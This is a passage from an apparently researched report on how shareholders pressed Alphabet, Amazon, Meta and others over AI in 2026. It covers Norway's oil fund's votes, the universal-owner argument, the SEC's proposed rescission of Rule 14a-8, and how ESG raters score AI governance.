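Support was also weak at other companies. Median support for AI proposals across the US market was about 10% in 2026. Technology companies such as IBM have also received them, and Walmart was one of the few targets outside the sector. United for Respect asked Walmart to report on how AI affects its workers' well-being. Unlike the group's proposal at Amazon, this one asked only for disclosure, but shareholders still rejected it on June 4, according to Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026). A night worker who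 spoke for the proposal blamed AI-driven standards for injuries, burnout and high staff turnover.

NorthStar Asset Management asked Digital Realty, which owns data centers, to report on water-related risks, particularly in drought-prone areas. Against the trend, support rose from 10.4% in 2025 to 22.5% in 2026. Water is an obvious business risk for a company whose data centers depend on it, so investors could support the proposal without taking a view on AI in general. At Alphabet, where data centers are one part of a much larger business, the water proposal won 1.5%.

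### No vote on catastrophic risk

None of the shareholder proposals on the 2026 ballots at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Meta's ten proposals covered subjects such as AI data, hate speech, child safety and executive pay, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026). One of them, reproduced in PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment*, urged the board to oversee an assessment of how Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbots to personalize advertising and content. Glass Lewis' examples from 2024 to 2026 include proposals on the effects of AI advertising on human rights, discrimination by generative AI, deepfakes and the environmental costs of data centers, but none on biological weapons or loss of control.

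Proponents in 2026 also did not ask about the frontier safety frameworks that Google, Meta and Amazon have all published. In these documents, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for in its most advanced models and says what it will do if a model acquires them. Shareholders could have asked whether the company had followed its framework, who checked the test results, or whether it had ever delayed a model because of them.

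SHARE's proposal on the audit committee came closest to covering the most dangerous models. It asked for formal oversight of how Alphabet develops and deploys AI, which could include those models. But the risks it named were to the human rights of users and others, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The National Legal and Policy Center's request covered risks to "public welfare", but only those from misusing data.

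The absence probably has more to do with who files proposals than with the rules. Unions, religious investors, climate groups and conservative organizations file most of them, and each brings its existing concerns to AI. A request for a yearly report on how Alphabet applies its own safety framework would closely resemble the disclosure requests that have done best, and the company would find it hard to dismiss as micromanagement. Whether investors would support such a request is unknown, because the 7.6% average comes from votes on other requests, mainly for reports on climate, data and misinformation.

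### Investors who ask about returns

Some shareholders have pressed companies to use more AI, and with greater success. According to Westcott, the hedge fund Starboard Value urged TripAdvisor, the travel website, to adopt AI faster to cut costs and improve its profit margins. TripAdvisor settled by giving Starboard four of the ten seats on an expanded board, which is far more influence than an investor gets from a defeated request for a report. Another fund, Irenic Capital Management, made similar demands of Snap, the social media company, which announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and adopt more AI. Snap may have planned some of this anyway.

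For the 2027 meetings, SOC Investment Group, which represents a coalition of unions, has filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle about whether spending on AI pays off. All four companies are building large data centers. Although the proposals are about money, *Artificial Intelligence*, a page about the group's campaigns, mentions that leading AI labs themselves acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society".

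SOC Investment Group wants Amazon's board to report the company's return on its investments in AI data centers, its own models and AI labs such as Anthropic. The report would also state how much future revenue Amazon needs to match its returns of the past ten years. If a company had historically earned 15% a year on its investments, $200 billion of new data centers would have to bring in $30 billion of profit a year to match that rate. Shareholders could then compare the required revenue with what Amazon's AI products earn.

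Amazon's spending and commitments are large enough to worry even investors who have no interest in safety. In its supporting statement, SOC Investment Group puts Amazon's capital spending at about $220 billion in 2026, up from $4.6 billion in 2015. Over the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its operating costs and capital spending, was minus $42 billion. It also had $267 billion in commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet.

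SOC Investment Group also points to a 7% fall in Amazon's shares after its third-quarter results, which it attributes to capital spending that exceeded analysts' forecasts by nearly $19 billion. Quarterly results contain other news, so the spending may not explain the whole fall. United for Respect made a similar but weaker argument in its proposal for a worker council. It presented a 5.6% fall in February 2026 as a sign that investors were worried about "AI-driven restructuring", but the article it cited was about Amazon spending far more than analysts had expected.

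Patterson and colleagues found large institutions willing to support requests like these, which would give investors financially useful information and leave decisions to the board. But companies may find them easier to exclude than proposals about public harm, because how much a company invests, and in what, is close to the center of ordinary business.

A report of this kind could still affect how fast Amazon builds AI. If it showed poor returns, shareholders would have a financial reason to ask for less spending, whatever they thought about safety. They would be harder to persuade that the company should slow down if the returns were good.

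## Norway's oil fund and Alphabet's government contracts

At Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, shareholders also voted on Proposal 11, which concerned how governments use Google's cloud and AI services. More than 40 investors campaigned for it, and the manager of Norway's oil fund announced its support before the meeting. The proposal won 6% of the vote. The fund publishes its expectations, votes and reasons, so this case shows better than most how a large institution reaches a position on AI.

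### What the investors asked

Zevin Asset Management, a Boston firm, led the campaign. The proposal requested a public report on the risks to Alphabet from gaps in its control over customer and user data in Google Services and Google Cloud. The report would evaluate how those gaps could lead Google's products to facilitate "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" by governments. It would also recommend ways to reduce the risk.

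Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026), a public appeal to other shareholders, uses Project Nimbus as its main example. Nimbus is a cloud contract with the Israeli government that also covers its military. The notice also cites US immigration enforcement, Google's expansion in Saudi Arabia, and Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to analyze drone images. The Maven evidence is weak because Zevin's sources for it date from 2017 and 2018.

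The campaign was partly a response to Google's decision in February 2025 to remove from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain surveillance technologies. Zevin argued that investors now had to rely on Google's contracts and internal controls, which they could not see. Marcela Pinilla, Zevin's director of sustainable investing, wanted to know whether Google can see what a government does with its tools and would step in if it found misuse (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*).

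Zevin did not ask Alphabet to restore the pledge or give up a contract. Zevin's supporters also stressed Alphabet's own interests. Kamil Zabielski of Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, said that poor safeguards could lead to legal costs and reputational damage that reduce long-term shareholder value. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad, a Muslim faith-based investment firm, worried that Alphabet would struggle to recruit talented people.

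The proposal and the supporting statement on the ballot, which PRI reproduces, never mention AI. They discuss privacy fines and Chrome's "incognito mode" alongside Project Nimbus. When the Italian asset manager Anima explained its vote in favor, it mentioned only the costs and risks of collecting, using and distributing user data. Some supporters may have cared more about ordinary privacy than about military AI.

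### Alphabet's answer and the vote

Alphabet (2026) called the report duplicative and a poor use of resources. The board pointed to its existing disclosures and to the Risk and Compliance Committee, which oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Zevin replied that Alphabet does not disclose how a high-risk contract reaches the board, what triggers a closer review, or whether directors see risk assessments of particular deployments.

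The two sides also disagreed about human rights oversight. Zevin complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the committees' charters in 2025. Responding to SHARE's separate proposal on AI oversight, the board said that the full board is responsible for the human rights risks of AI, and that broadly worded charters let committees adapt as risks arise. Investors can't tell from this response how often directors discuss the subject.

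Some investors campaigned against Proposal 11. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser that follows Jewish values, argued that its focus on Project Nimbus singled out Israel. Zevin said the request covered every jurisdiction.

The proposal received 744 million votes for and 11.6 billion against. That is 6.0% of the total, or at least 13% of the independent vote after correcting for founder control. Two human rights proposals at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, did much better in December 2025. GeekWire reported that the one on customer misuse won about 26% and the one on data centers in countries with poor human rights records won more than 27%. Founder control therefore explains only part of the gap. The breadth of Zevin's request and the protests over Microsoft's work for the Israeli military may explain some of the rest.

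The coalition's members managed $1.15 trillion but directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of a company worth $4.4 trillion. The Norwegian fund held 1.29% in May 2025, according to Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Alphabet Inc* (2025). About half of Alphabet's publicly traded shares carry votes. If the same was true of the fund's shares, it cast roughly 80 million votes, about a tenth of the total in favor. Most of the support came from investors outside both the coalition and the fund.

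### How the Norwegian fund decides

Norges Bank Investment Management runs the fund for Norway's Ministry of Finance, which requires it to seek the highest possible return at an acceptable risk. Its *Responsible investment 2025* presents its sustainability work as part of that goal.

The fund set out its expectations on AI in August 2023. Nicolai Tangen, its chief executive, and Carine Smith Ihenacho, its chief governance officer, wrote *Responsible artificial intelligence*. The paper says boards should be accountable for how companies develop and use AI, and calls for transparency and strong risk management. It says companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and should have outsiders verify and regularly audit them. It also calls for additional controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks to people or society. This comes closer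 to the frontier safety frameworks than anything on the 2026 ballots at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

The fund applies narrower tests when it votes. It considers supporting a well-founded request for reasonable disclosure if the company's reporting is inadequate. It opposes a proposal if the issue is not material, the company has no significant gaps in managing or reporting the risk, or the proposal would impose a strategy or detailed methods.

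The table shows how the fund voted on AI and related human rights proposals between December 2024 and June 2026. Palantir, which appears in one row, sells data analysis software.

| Subject | Meetings | The fund's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data used to develop AI | Microsoft 2024 and 2025, Amazon 2025, Alphabet 2026, Meta 2026 | Against all five |
| Data centers and climate commitments | Amazon 2025 and 2026, Alphabet 2026, Meta 2026 | Against all four |
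| Board oversight of AI | Amazon 2025, Alphabet 2026 | Against both |
| AI tools for oil and gas | Microsoft 2024 and 2025 | Against both |
| AI-generated misinformation | Microsoft 2024, Alphabet 2026 | For both |
| Privacy and AI chatbots | Meta 2026 | For |
| Countries with human rights concerns | Microsoft 2024 and 2025 | For both |
| Customer data and government use | Alphabet 2026 | For |
| Checks on human rights risks | Microsoft 2025, Meta 2026, Palantir 2026 | Against at Microsoft, for at the other two |

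These votes do not follow from the fund's expectations alone. The fund wants companies to explain how they train AI, but it opposed every request for a report on training data. It also opposed writing AI oversight into a committee charter at Alphabet, although it holds boards accountable for AI. In these cases Norges Bank Investment Management said that the company did not appear to have significant gaps. A fund can believe that an issue matters and still decide that a particular company handles it well enough.

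Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's oil fund, used the same standard paragraph to explain its support for Proposal 11 and for the misinformation report at Alphabet. It used that paragraph again at Meta, even for a proposal on antisemitism and hate. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the fund thought Alphabet was failing to disclose, or how it judged those gaps.

The contrast with Microsoft is especially hard to explain. In December 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management opposed a proposal there on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services that closely resembled the one it backed at Alphabet six months later. On the same ballot, it supported the proposal for a report on countries with human rights concerns. Because the fund split its votes, Reuters could report that it would vote against Microsoft's management (Fouche and Adomaitis), while Bloomberg could report that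 it was backing the company (Skjeseth, *Norway*, 2025).

Google had recently dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and the fund may have seen this as the kind of gap it wants companies to fix. Norwegian politics may also have mattered. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* links the fund's votes at Palantir to growing pressure from the Norwegian public, and Tangen described the debate over the fund's investments in Israel as complex and challenging. But that debate was already under way when the fund sided with Microsoft on customer misuse, so political pressure can't be the whole explanation.

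The fund announces its votes before the meeting. Smith Ihenacho writes that others take notice when it does, and Pinilla thought its support showed that the campaign was more than "a handful of investors picking on Alphabet". Any effect on other voters is hard to detect in a 6% result. The fund also voted to re-elect all ten of Alphabet's directors, including those who had rejected the report.

### The large US managers and the proxy advisers

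Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street held 7.6%, 6.6% and 3.4% of Alphabet in 2025. If they held voting and non-voting shares in the usual proportion, they had about 1.1 billion votes in total. BlackRock disclosed somewhat less voting power in 2026 than this method implies, and scaling all three down to match gives about 0.9 billion votes. Both estimates are well above the 744 million votes Proposal 11 received, so the three managers can't all have backed it with all their shares.

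The same calculation is less informative for other AI proposals. The misinformation report won 1.15 billion votes and the data report 1.51 billion, and either total could include the votes of all three managers or none of them. Vanguard and BlackRock had probably opposed the AI report at Apple in 2024, while Legal & General and the Norwegian fund supported it. But Legal & General owned only 0.6% of Alphabet, so its vote could make little difference to the result there.

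The proxy advisers use tests similar to the Norwegian fund's but reach different conclusions. In 2025, Glass Lewis supported the data proposal at Alphabet because more disclosure would help shareholders understand how the company manages AI risks. It also supported an independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights. It opposed a proposal on discrimination by generative AI and another on checks in conflict zones, which is similar in subject to Proposal 11.

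In 2026, the Norwegian fund voted against ISS's recommendations on both the data report and the misinformation report at Alphabet. All these institutions say they favor useful disclosure where a company falls short, but a proponent can't predict their votes from their policies because each decision depends on how the institution judges the company's existing reports.

### The universal owner argument

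Norway's oil fund is close to being a universal owner, a fund that owns a slice of nearly the whole market. In 2024 it held about 1.5% of all listed shares worldwide, in nearly 9,000 companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). Because such a fund bears part of the loss when one company harms others, it should want restraint in some cases where an investor who owned only the harmful company would not.

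Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, in a stock market worth $100 trillion. By skipping some safety tests, it can release a product early and add $10 billion to its own value. The product then enables fraud and outages that cost other listed companies $30 billion. An investor who owns 1.5% of the AI company and nothing else gains $150 million. A fund that owns 1.5% of every company gains the same $150 million but loses $450 million on its other shares, for a net loss of $300 million:

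fund's result = 1.5% × ($10 billion − $30 billion) = −$300 million

Catastrophic risk makes the difference much larger. Suppose instead that the early release creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping out the whole market. The expected loss is $100 billion, of which only $1 billion falls on the AI company. The investor who owns only that company still expects to gain $135 million (1.5% of $9 billion), while the universal owner expects to lose $1.35 billion (1.5% of $90 billion).

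But a universal owner bears only the harm that reaches its portfolio. If households suffer $25 billion of the $30 billion in the first example and listed companies suffer $5 billion, the fund gains $75 million from the early release. Government surveillance of dissidents, one of Zevin's main concerns, could do terrible harm while barely affecting the stock market. Under this argument, a fund has a much stronger financial reason to worry about a global disaster than about Project Nimbus.

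Tangen and Smith Ihenacho write that the Norwegian fund, as a long-term, diversified investor, expects to benefit from comprehensive regulation of AI. Unlike pressure on one company, regulation also restrains the rivals that might otherwise take its customers. However, the fund says it does not lobby or engage with members of parliament or foreign governments. It answered 34 public consultations in 2025, but AI is not among the subjects it lists, which are corporate reporting, governance, shareholder rights, climate and nature.

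### Why universal owners may not act

Legal duties limit what these funds can ask for and what they can get. Under the Delaware ruling in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a board could properly refuse to sacrifice its company's profits to benefit a fund's other holdings. Similarly, an asset manager that runs both a technology fund and a whole-market fund can't easily sacrifice the technology fund's returns to benefit its other clients. The Norwegian fund has a single ultimate owner, the Norwegian people, but its rule against imposing a strategy would exclude most direct proposals for a company to slow down.

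Universal owners also have large investments in AI. In June 2025 the Norwegian fund's largest shareholding was Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and its second largest was a $50 billion stake in Microsoft. If AI companies made up $20 trillion of the hypothetical market and a general slowdown cut their value by 2%, shareholders would lose $400 billion, including $6 billion for the Norwegian fund. The slowdown would benefit shareholders financially only if it prevented more than $400 billion of expected harm to the portfolio. The loss would appear in this year's accounts, but the disaster the slowdown was meant to prevent might never have happened anyway.

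Funds can also leave campaigning to one another. In the first example, stopping the early release saves the whole market $20 billion. If a campaign costs $1 million and raises the chance of stopping the release by one percentage point, a fund with 1.5% of the market can expect to save $3 million, more than the campaign costs. A fund with 0.01% can expect to save only $20,000, so it would do better to let someone else pay. At a company like Alphabet, where the founders can defeat any proposal, a campaign may raise the chance of success by much less, and even the largest fund may have no financial reason to run one.

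Relatively small firms led the campaign at Alphabet, and several of them serve clients who choose investments partly for ethical reasons. Those clients' values probably explain the campaign better than the universal owner argument does, since that argument suggests that the biggest owners would be the most likely to lead.

### Investor coalitions

Investors can reduce the free-riding problem by sharing the work. The coalition behind Proposal 11 published an open letter to Alphabet's board on April 20, 2026, according to ImpactAlpha's *Google's business is now dependent on AI*. The coalition also asked to meet management. Zevin handled the filing and made the case to other shareholders, so the rest could add their names with little effort.

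The International Corporate Governance Network, a much larger group, has published general expectations on AI. Its leading members are responsible for about $77 trillion in assets, according to *Responsible AI*, an article by the Nordic law firm Hannes Snellman. Like the Norwegian fund, the network asks for board oversight, risk management, transparency and explainable systems. Investors with very different voting records can agree on such broad language because it doesn't commit them to support any particular proposal.

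The effect of this engagement on company disclosures is difficult to measure. The Norwegian fund reported 3,198 company meetings in 2025, but that figure covers all subjects and measures effort, not results. Counting AI disclosures would also be misleading at Alphabet, which has reported every year since 2019 on how it applies its AI principles and would probably have continued without the campaign. A better test would be whether Alphabet starts to publish the details that Zevin found missing, such as what triggers a closer review of a government contract. If Alphabet published them and similar companies that investors had not engaged with did not, the coalition could reasonably claim some of the credit.

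## The US plan to end the shareholder proposal rule

Zevin could put its questions about government contracts to every Alphabet shareholder because Rule 14a-8 required the company to print them. The SEC now plans to abolish the rule. SEC staff had already stopped ruling on most disputes over which proposals companies can leave off the ballot, so the 2026 season gives some idea of how companies treat AI proposals when no regulator checks their reasons for excluding them.

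### How the SEC withdrew

In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, questioned whether Delaware law gives shareholders any right to vote on advisory proposals. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as having "high confidence" that SEC staff would let a company exclude such a proposal if a lawyer's opinion said shareholders had no such right.

On November 17 the SEC (2025) announced that its staff would not rule on most no-action requests for the 2026 season, citing a backlog after the long government shutdown. Companies still had to notify the SEC and the proponent at least 80 days before filing their proxy statement. If a company declared without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, the staff would reply that it "will not object", but would not check whether the basis was sound.

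The staff continued to rule on only one ground, that a proposal is not a proper subject for shareholders under state law. Atkins had encouraged this argument, but no company used it all season, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). Companies probably saw little reason to test a disputed legal theory when a declaration alone would get them a letter.

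President Trump added pressure on December 11, 2025, with the executive order *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*. In it, he accused ISS and Glass Lewis of using their power to advance political agendas, and directed the SEC to enforce anti-fraud law against proxy advisers, examine whether investment managers coordinate their votes through them, and consider revising or rescinding Rule 14a-8. The order does not mention AI, but an adviser that fears an investigation has a reason to support fewer social proposals, including those about AI.

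On August 14, 2026, the SEC staff stopped answering no-action requests altogether, including those based on state law, and ended the "will not object" letters. A company that excludes a proposal now only has to send in a notice with its reasons.

### The September proposal

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8 and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. It also proposed changing Rule 14a-4, which affects proposals that shareholders bring to a meeting without using Rule 14a-8.

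Under the current Rule 14a-4, a shareholder can notify the company of a proposal, file separate voting papers and send them to the holders of enough shares to pass it. The company must then print the proposal on its own proxy card or give up voting its shareholders' proxies on it. The AFL-CIO and the United Mine Workers used this process in 2024 at the coal producer Warrior Met Coal. *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*, by Ising, Mueller and colleagues, describes how the unions effectively forced the company to print all five of their advisory proposals.

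The amended rule would let a company leave such proposals off its proxy card and still vote against them with the proxies it receives. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), the company would have to describe the proposal and its intended vote in the proxy statement, refer to that description on the card, and provide a box that shareholders can check to withhold their votes. One box could cover every such proposal. If holders of 70% of the shares returned the card and nobody checked the box, the company could cast all 70% against an AI proposal, including the votes of people who would have supported it. The SEC's release also considers the opposite default.

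The public comment period closed on November 20. McRitchie (2026), who was the plaintiff in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* and is campaigning against the change, wrote in *Lobby Day* on December 1 that a final vote could come before the 2027 season. Experts told Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, that lawsuits could challenge and pause the rescission. Rule 14a-8 remains in force for now, but without the staff's rulings.

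### The 2026 season

The most detailed public counts come from ISS. Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* reports what happened to environmental and social proposals, the category that includes most AI proposals. Percentages are shares of each year's filings.

| Environmental and social proposals, to June 30 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 482 | 275 |
| Voted on | 239 (50%) | 162 (59%) |
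| Excluded by the company | 111 (23%) | 59 (21%) |
| Withdrawn by the proponent | 132 (27%) | 54 (20%) |

In 2026, companies excluded about the same share of these proposals as in 2025, which was already a bad year for proponents because SEC staff had issued guidance that February making exclusion easier. The share that reached a vote rose mainly because proponents withdrew fewer proposals. Mishra thinks companies were less willing to negotiate because they expected the proposals to get little support.

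ISS found that average support for environmental and social proposals fell to 9.7%, from 10.6% in 2025 and 15.5% in 2024. It also counted 18 AI proposals. The 13 that reached a ballot averaged 7.8% support, down from 10.4% a year earlier.

Other trackers include governance proposals, on subjects such as independent board chairs. The data firm DragonGC counted 334 shareholder proposals of every kind that went to a vote in the year to June 2026, down from 391 the year before. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues) found that 13 passed, all on governance. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) found that the percentage of proposals excluded rose slightly.

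Glass Lewis' figures, which Jenkins (2026) summarizes, are harder to interpret. Filings fell by as much as 47% while votes fell by only about 12.4%, which Jenkins attributes largely to a 48.5% drop in exclusion requests. But if requests fell by about as much as filings, companies were trying to exclude the same proportion of proposals as before, and the drop can't explain why a much larger share reached a vote. Proponents may have withdrawn fewer of them, as in ISS's data. Filings may also have fallen less than reported, because filing counts, unlike vote counts, can miss proposals that are settled quietly. Westcott bases her own filing numbers on securities filings, proponents' websites and media reports, none of which may mention such a proposal, and Mishra believes the SEC's withdrawal pushed more proponents into private talks.

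The overall exclusion rate also doesn't show whose proposals were excluded. Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026) found that companies were much more likely to challenge individual activists than institutions. Morrison's *Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Trends* (2026) reports that companies had excluded no proposals from institutional investors for meetings held through April, down from five in the same period of 2025. A pension fund can sue and can vote against directors, so a company has more to lose by excluding its proposal.

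Atkins told a conference in July that the staff's withdrawal "did not create the chaos that many feared", according to Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell in *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. He cited steady exclusion rates and only six lawsuits. Ising and colleagues report a significant increase in litigation that same season. Six lawsuits can still be a significant increase, because proponents used to have a free alternative to court. The small number does not show that proponents accepted the other exclusions as fair, because suing costs far more than most small shareholders could hope to gain.

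### Amazon's seven exclusions

Amazon used the new system much more than the averages suggest. In 2025, four of the eight proposals that shareholders voted on were ones Amazon had tried to exclude. In 2026, it moved to exclude seven, and none of them reached the ballot. Their subjects included AI, diversity, human rights, lobbying and plastic pollution, according to Minerva Analytics' *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*.

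Boardroom Alpha lists the four proposals that remained: two on climate commitments, including the one on AI data centers, one on charitable partnerships, and one on an independent board chair. An earlier version of the excluded proposal on government AI services had won about twice the average support for AI proposals in 2026.

The staff might have accepted some of Amazon's reasons under its 2025 guidance, so the comparison doesn't show that all seven exclusions were improper. But Amazon benefited from the change, because in 2025 it had to persuade the staff, while in 2026 its own declaration was enough to exclude a proposal unless a proponent sued.

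### The case for rescission and the reply

The SEC's main argument is legal. Congress gave it power over how companies and others solicit proxies, but it now reads that power as excluding decisions about which subjects shareholders may vote on. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, says those decisions belong to the states. On this view, loosening or tightening the rule would not help, because the SEC would still be making those decisions. Atkins also expects states to compete for companies by designing sensible systems. Critics quoted by Webb and Gambetta instead fear a "race to bottom" because managers usually have more influence than small shareholders over where a company incorporates.

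The SEC adopted the first version of the rule in 1942 because most shareholders voted by proxy and never attended the meeting. Its chairman told Congress the following year that a shareholder who spoke at the meeting could address only "the assembled proxies". The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) calls many of the original justifications unproven or less compelling today. Activists can reach other investors more cheaply than in 1942, but most shareholders still vote by proxy.

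Atkins also complains that a small minority dominates the process. He says that one person was responsible for about 41% of the proposals voted on in the 2026 season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority. Based on DragonGC's total, that would be about 137 proposals and 11 wins, or most of the 13 proposals that passed. The person is probably John Chevedden, who has long filed governance proposals, so the complaint has little to do with AI.

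According to McRitchie, the SEC estimates that rescinding the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. That works out to about 800 proposals a year, close to the number Ising and colleagues give for 2025. If filings fell by 47% in 2026, companies would save about $21 million a year. Even at $49,000 each, Amazon's seven excluded proposals would have cost it $343,000, a trivial amount for a company worth $2.8 trillion.

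Investors mainly object that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. Two state treasurers and several shareholder advocates defended the rule at a briefing in July. *Investors Mobilize to Defend Rule 14a-8* (2026) describes proposals as an "early-warning system" whose loss would increase litigation and shift power to managers. McRitchie adds that a proposal takes up about a page in a document the company already sends out. He cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that links passing a governance proposal to a 1.3% abnormal return.

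That research only weakly supports AI proposals, which mostly ask for reports and have not been passing. The early-warning argument fits them better. Investors asked Amazon about facial recognition in 2019, well before most shareholders were thinking about AI. But an early question is valuable only if the company acts on it, and nobody has measured how often an AI proposal prevented a loss.

### AI proposals under state law

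Without Rule 14a-8, the prospects of an AI proposal would depend on the company's state of incorporation and its bylaws. Alphabet and Amazon are incorporated in Delaware, Microsoft in Washington State, and Apple in California.

Delaware law lets shareholders bring "proper business" to an annual meeting, but it is unclear whether that includes advisory proposals. *The SEC, Delaware and the High Stakes for Investors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), which takes the investors' side, says that no known Delaware statute or case indicates that such proposals are improper. In the leading case, the state's Supreme Court found in 2008 that a proposed bylaw was a proper subject because it concerned the election of directors. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) concludes that the question remains open for advisory proposals on anything other than corporate governance.

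Most AI proposals fall into that uncertain category. A request to write AI oversight into a board committee's charter is easier to defend as a governance matter than a request for a report on misinformation or training data. But investors tend to dislike proposals that reorganize the board. SHARE's proposal at Alphabet, for example, received 3.7% of the vote. The AI proposals that would be safest under Delaware law may therefore be among the least popular.

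Even if shareholders had a clear right to raise a proposal at the meeting, the company would not have to print it. A proposal left off the printed ballot will probably get almost no votes, as United for Respect found at Amazon.

Texas already has stricter rules. Since 2025 it has let eligible companies require a proponent to hold $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of the voting stock, for at least six months, and to solicit the holders of 67% of the voting power. Under Rule 14a-8, as little as $2,000 of stock is enough, and the company distributes the proposal. A large asset manager could easily meet the $1 million test, but many religious investors and individuals could not. At a company with millions of shareholders, the solicitation could be expensive for any proponent.

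Exxon Mobil and Dell won shareholder approval in 2026 to move their incorporation to Texas. Westcott expects further moves in the near term mainly from companies with ties to Texas or high insider ownership. Founder-controlled companies such as Alphabet and Meta could count as having high insider ownership, though that alone doesn't mean they plan to move.

Companies could also write their own rules for printing shareholder proposals. Ising and colleagues, lawyers at Gibson Dunn, prefer objective tests, such as a significant ownership requirement, to disputes over what counts as ordinary business. Such tests could help a large fund make forceful requests. A request to delay a model's release would probably fail the ordinary business test today, but might qualify under a bylaw that considered only how many shares the proponent held. Small filers would lose access, and boards can often change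 bylaws without a shareholder vote. Microsoft's promise to preserve proposal rights lasts only through 2027.

### Other ways to press a company

Shareholders can vote against directors. In April 2026 SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups opposed the re-election of Amazon directors Jonathan Rubinstein, Andrew Ng, Patricia Stonesifer and Jamie Gorelick. All four were current or former members of the board's nominating and governance committee, and the groups blamed them for the seven exclusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026).

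Voting against a director threatens a company more than voting for a report, but it is a less clear sign of what the investor wants. In PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)*, the asset manager Mirabaud said it was responding to weaker shareholder rights and did not mention AI. Atkins noted that proxy advisers did not penalize most companies that excluded proposals, so directors may have little to fear. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' votes decide director elections.

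Investors could still send out their own voting papers, as the unions did at Warrior Met Coal. The change to Rule 14a-4 would remove much of the benefit of doing so, because the company would no longer have to choose between printing the proposal and losing the right to vote on it. The SEC would also abolish the public notice that Zevin used to campaign at Alphabet. Investors could make the same case elsewhere, but their arguments would no longer appear alongside the company's official filings.

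A books-and-records demand could sometimes produce more information than the reports shareholders request in AI proposals. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect certain company documents, including board minutes, if they have a proper purpose such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. After a serious AI incident, an investor could ask what the directors had learned about the system's test results. But the investor must first show a credible basis for suspicion, and the company can insist on confidentiality. Delaware also narrowed which documents are available in 2025. The procedure is better suited to investigating a failure than to asking about a risk in advance.

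Rescinding the rule would also end lawsuits that rely on Rule 14a-8 to get a proposal onto the ballot. Proponents could go to state court, but only to enforce rights they had under state law or the company's bylaws. Shareholders could still sue directors for failing to oversee a serious risk, though such cases are hard to win and normally come after the company has suffered a loss.

Private talks would continue, but smaller investors would have less to bargain with. In 2024, the AFL-CIO obtained disclosures from Comcast and Disney in exchange for withdrawing proposals that both companies would otherwise have had to put to a vote. BlackRock and Vanguard can get a meeting whether or not the rule survives, because of the shares they own.

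## How ESG ratings score AI governance

If shareholders lose the right to put questions about AI on the ballot, investors will depend more on what companies choose to publish. Many funds buy ESG ratings instead of reading those documents themselves. These ratings score how exposed a company is to environmental, social and governance risks and how well it manages them. Fund managers use the scores to pick shares, and index providers use them to build ESG indexes. An AI company that took safety seriously could therefore attract more investors without a shareholder vote, if the raters gave it credit.

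Four of the best-known raters are MSCI, Morningstar Sustainalytics, S&P Global and ISS, which also advises shareholders on how to vote. S&P Global now scores AI under its own heading. At MSCI, AI can affect a company's rating only through older topics such as privacy, product safety and board oversight, and the same seems to be true at Sustainalytics.

### What earns points

S&P Global bases its scores on the Corporate Sustainability Assessment, a questionnaire that thousands of companies complete each year. *Proposed Changes to the 2026 S&P Global Corporate Sustainability Assessment* (2026), by the consultancy Anthesis, describes a new criterion in the draft questions called "Sustainable Artificial Intelligence". In 2025 the topic was still in a section for future questions.

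Under the draft, S&P asks whether a company has a policy on responsible AI. The policy must be public, have the endorsement of the board or top executives, and cover at least one item from a list that includes data security, human involvement in critical decisions, transparency about how an AI system reaches its results, and a ban on manipulative AI. In a second question, S&P provides a checklist of responsible AI programs and asks whether an outside party has verified the company's AI management system. The examples Anthesis gives do not include testing models for dangerous abilities.

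For a third question, companies report what they invested in AI over four years, the extra revenue and savings it produced, and the return on the investment. They get additional credit for publishing the figures. SOC Investment Group wants much the same information from Amazon. This information may be useful to investors, but a company can earn these points without making any system safer.

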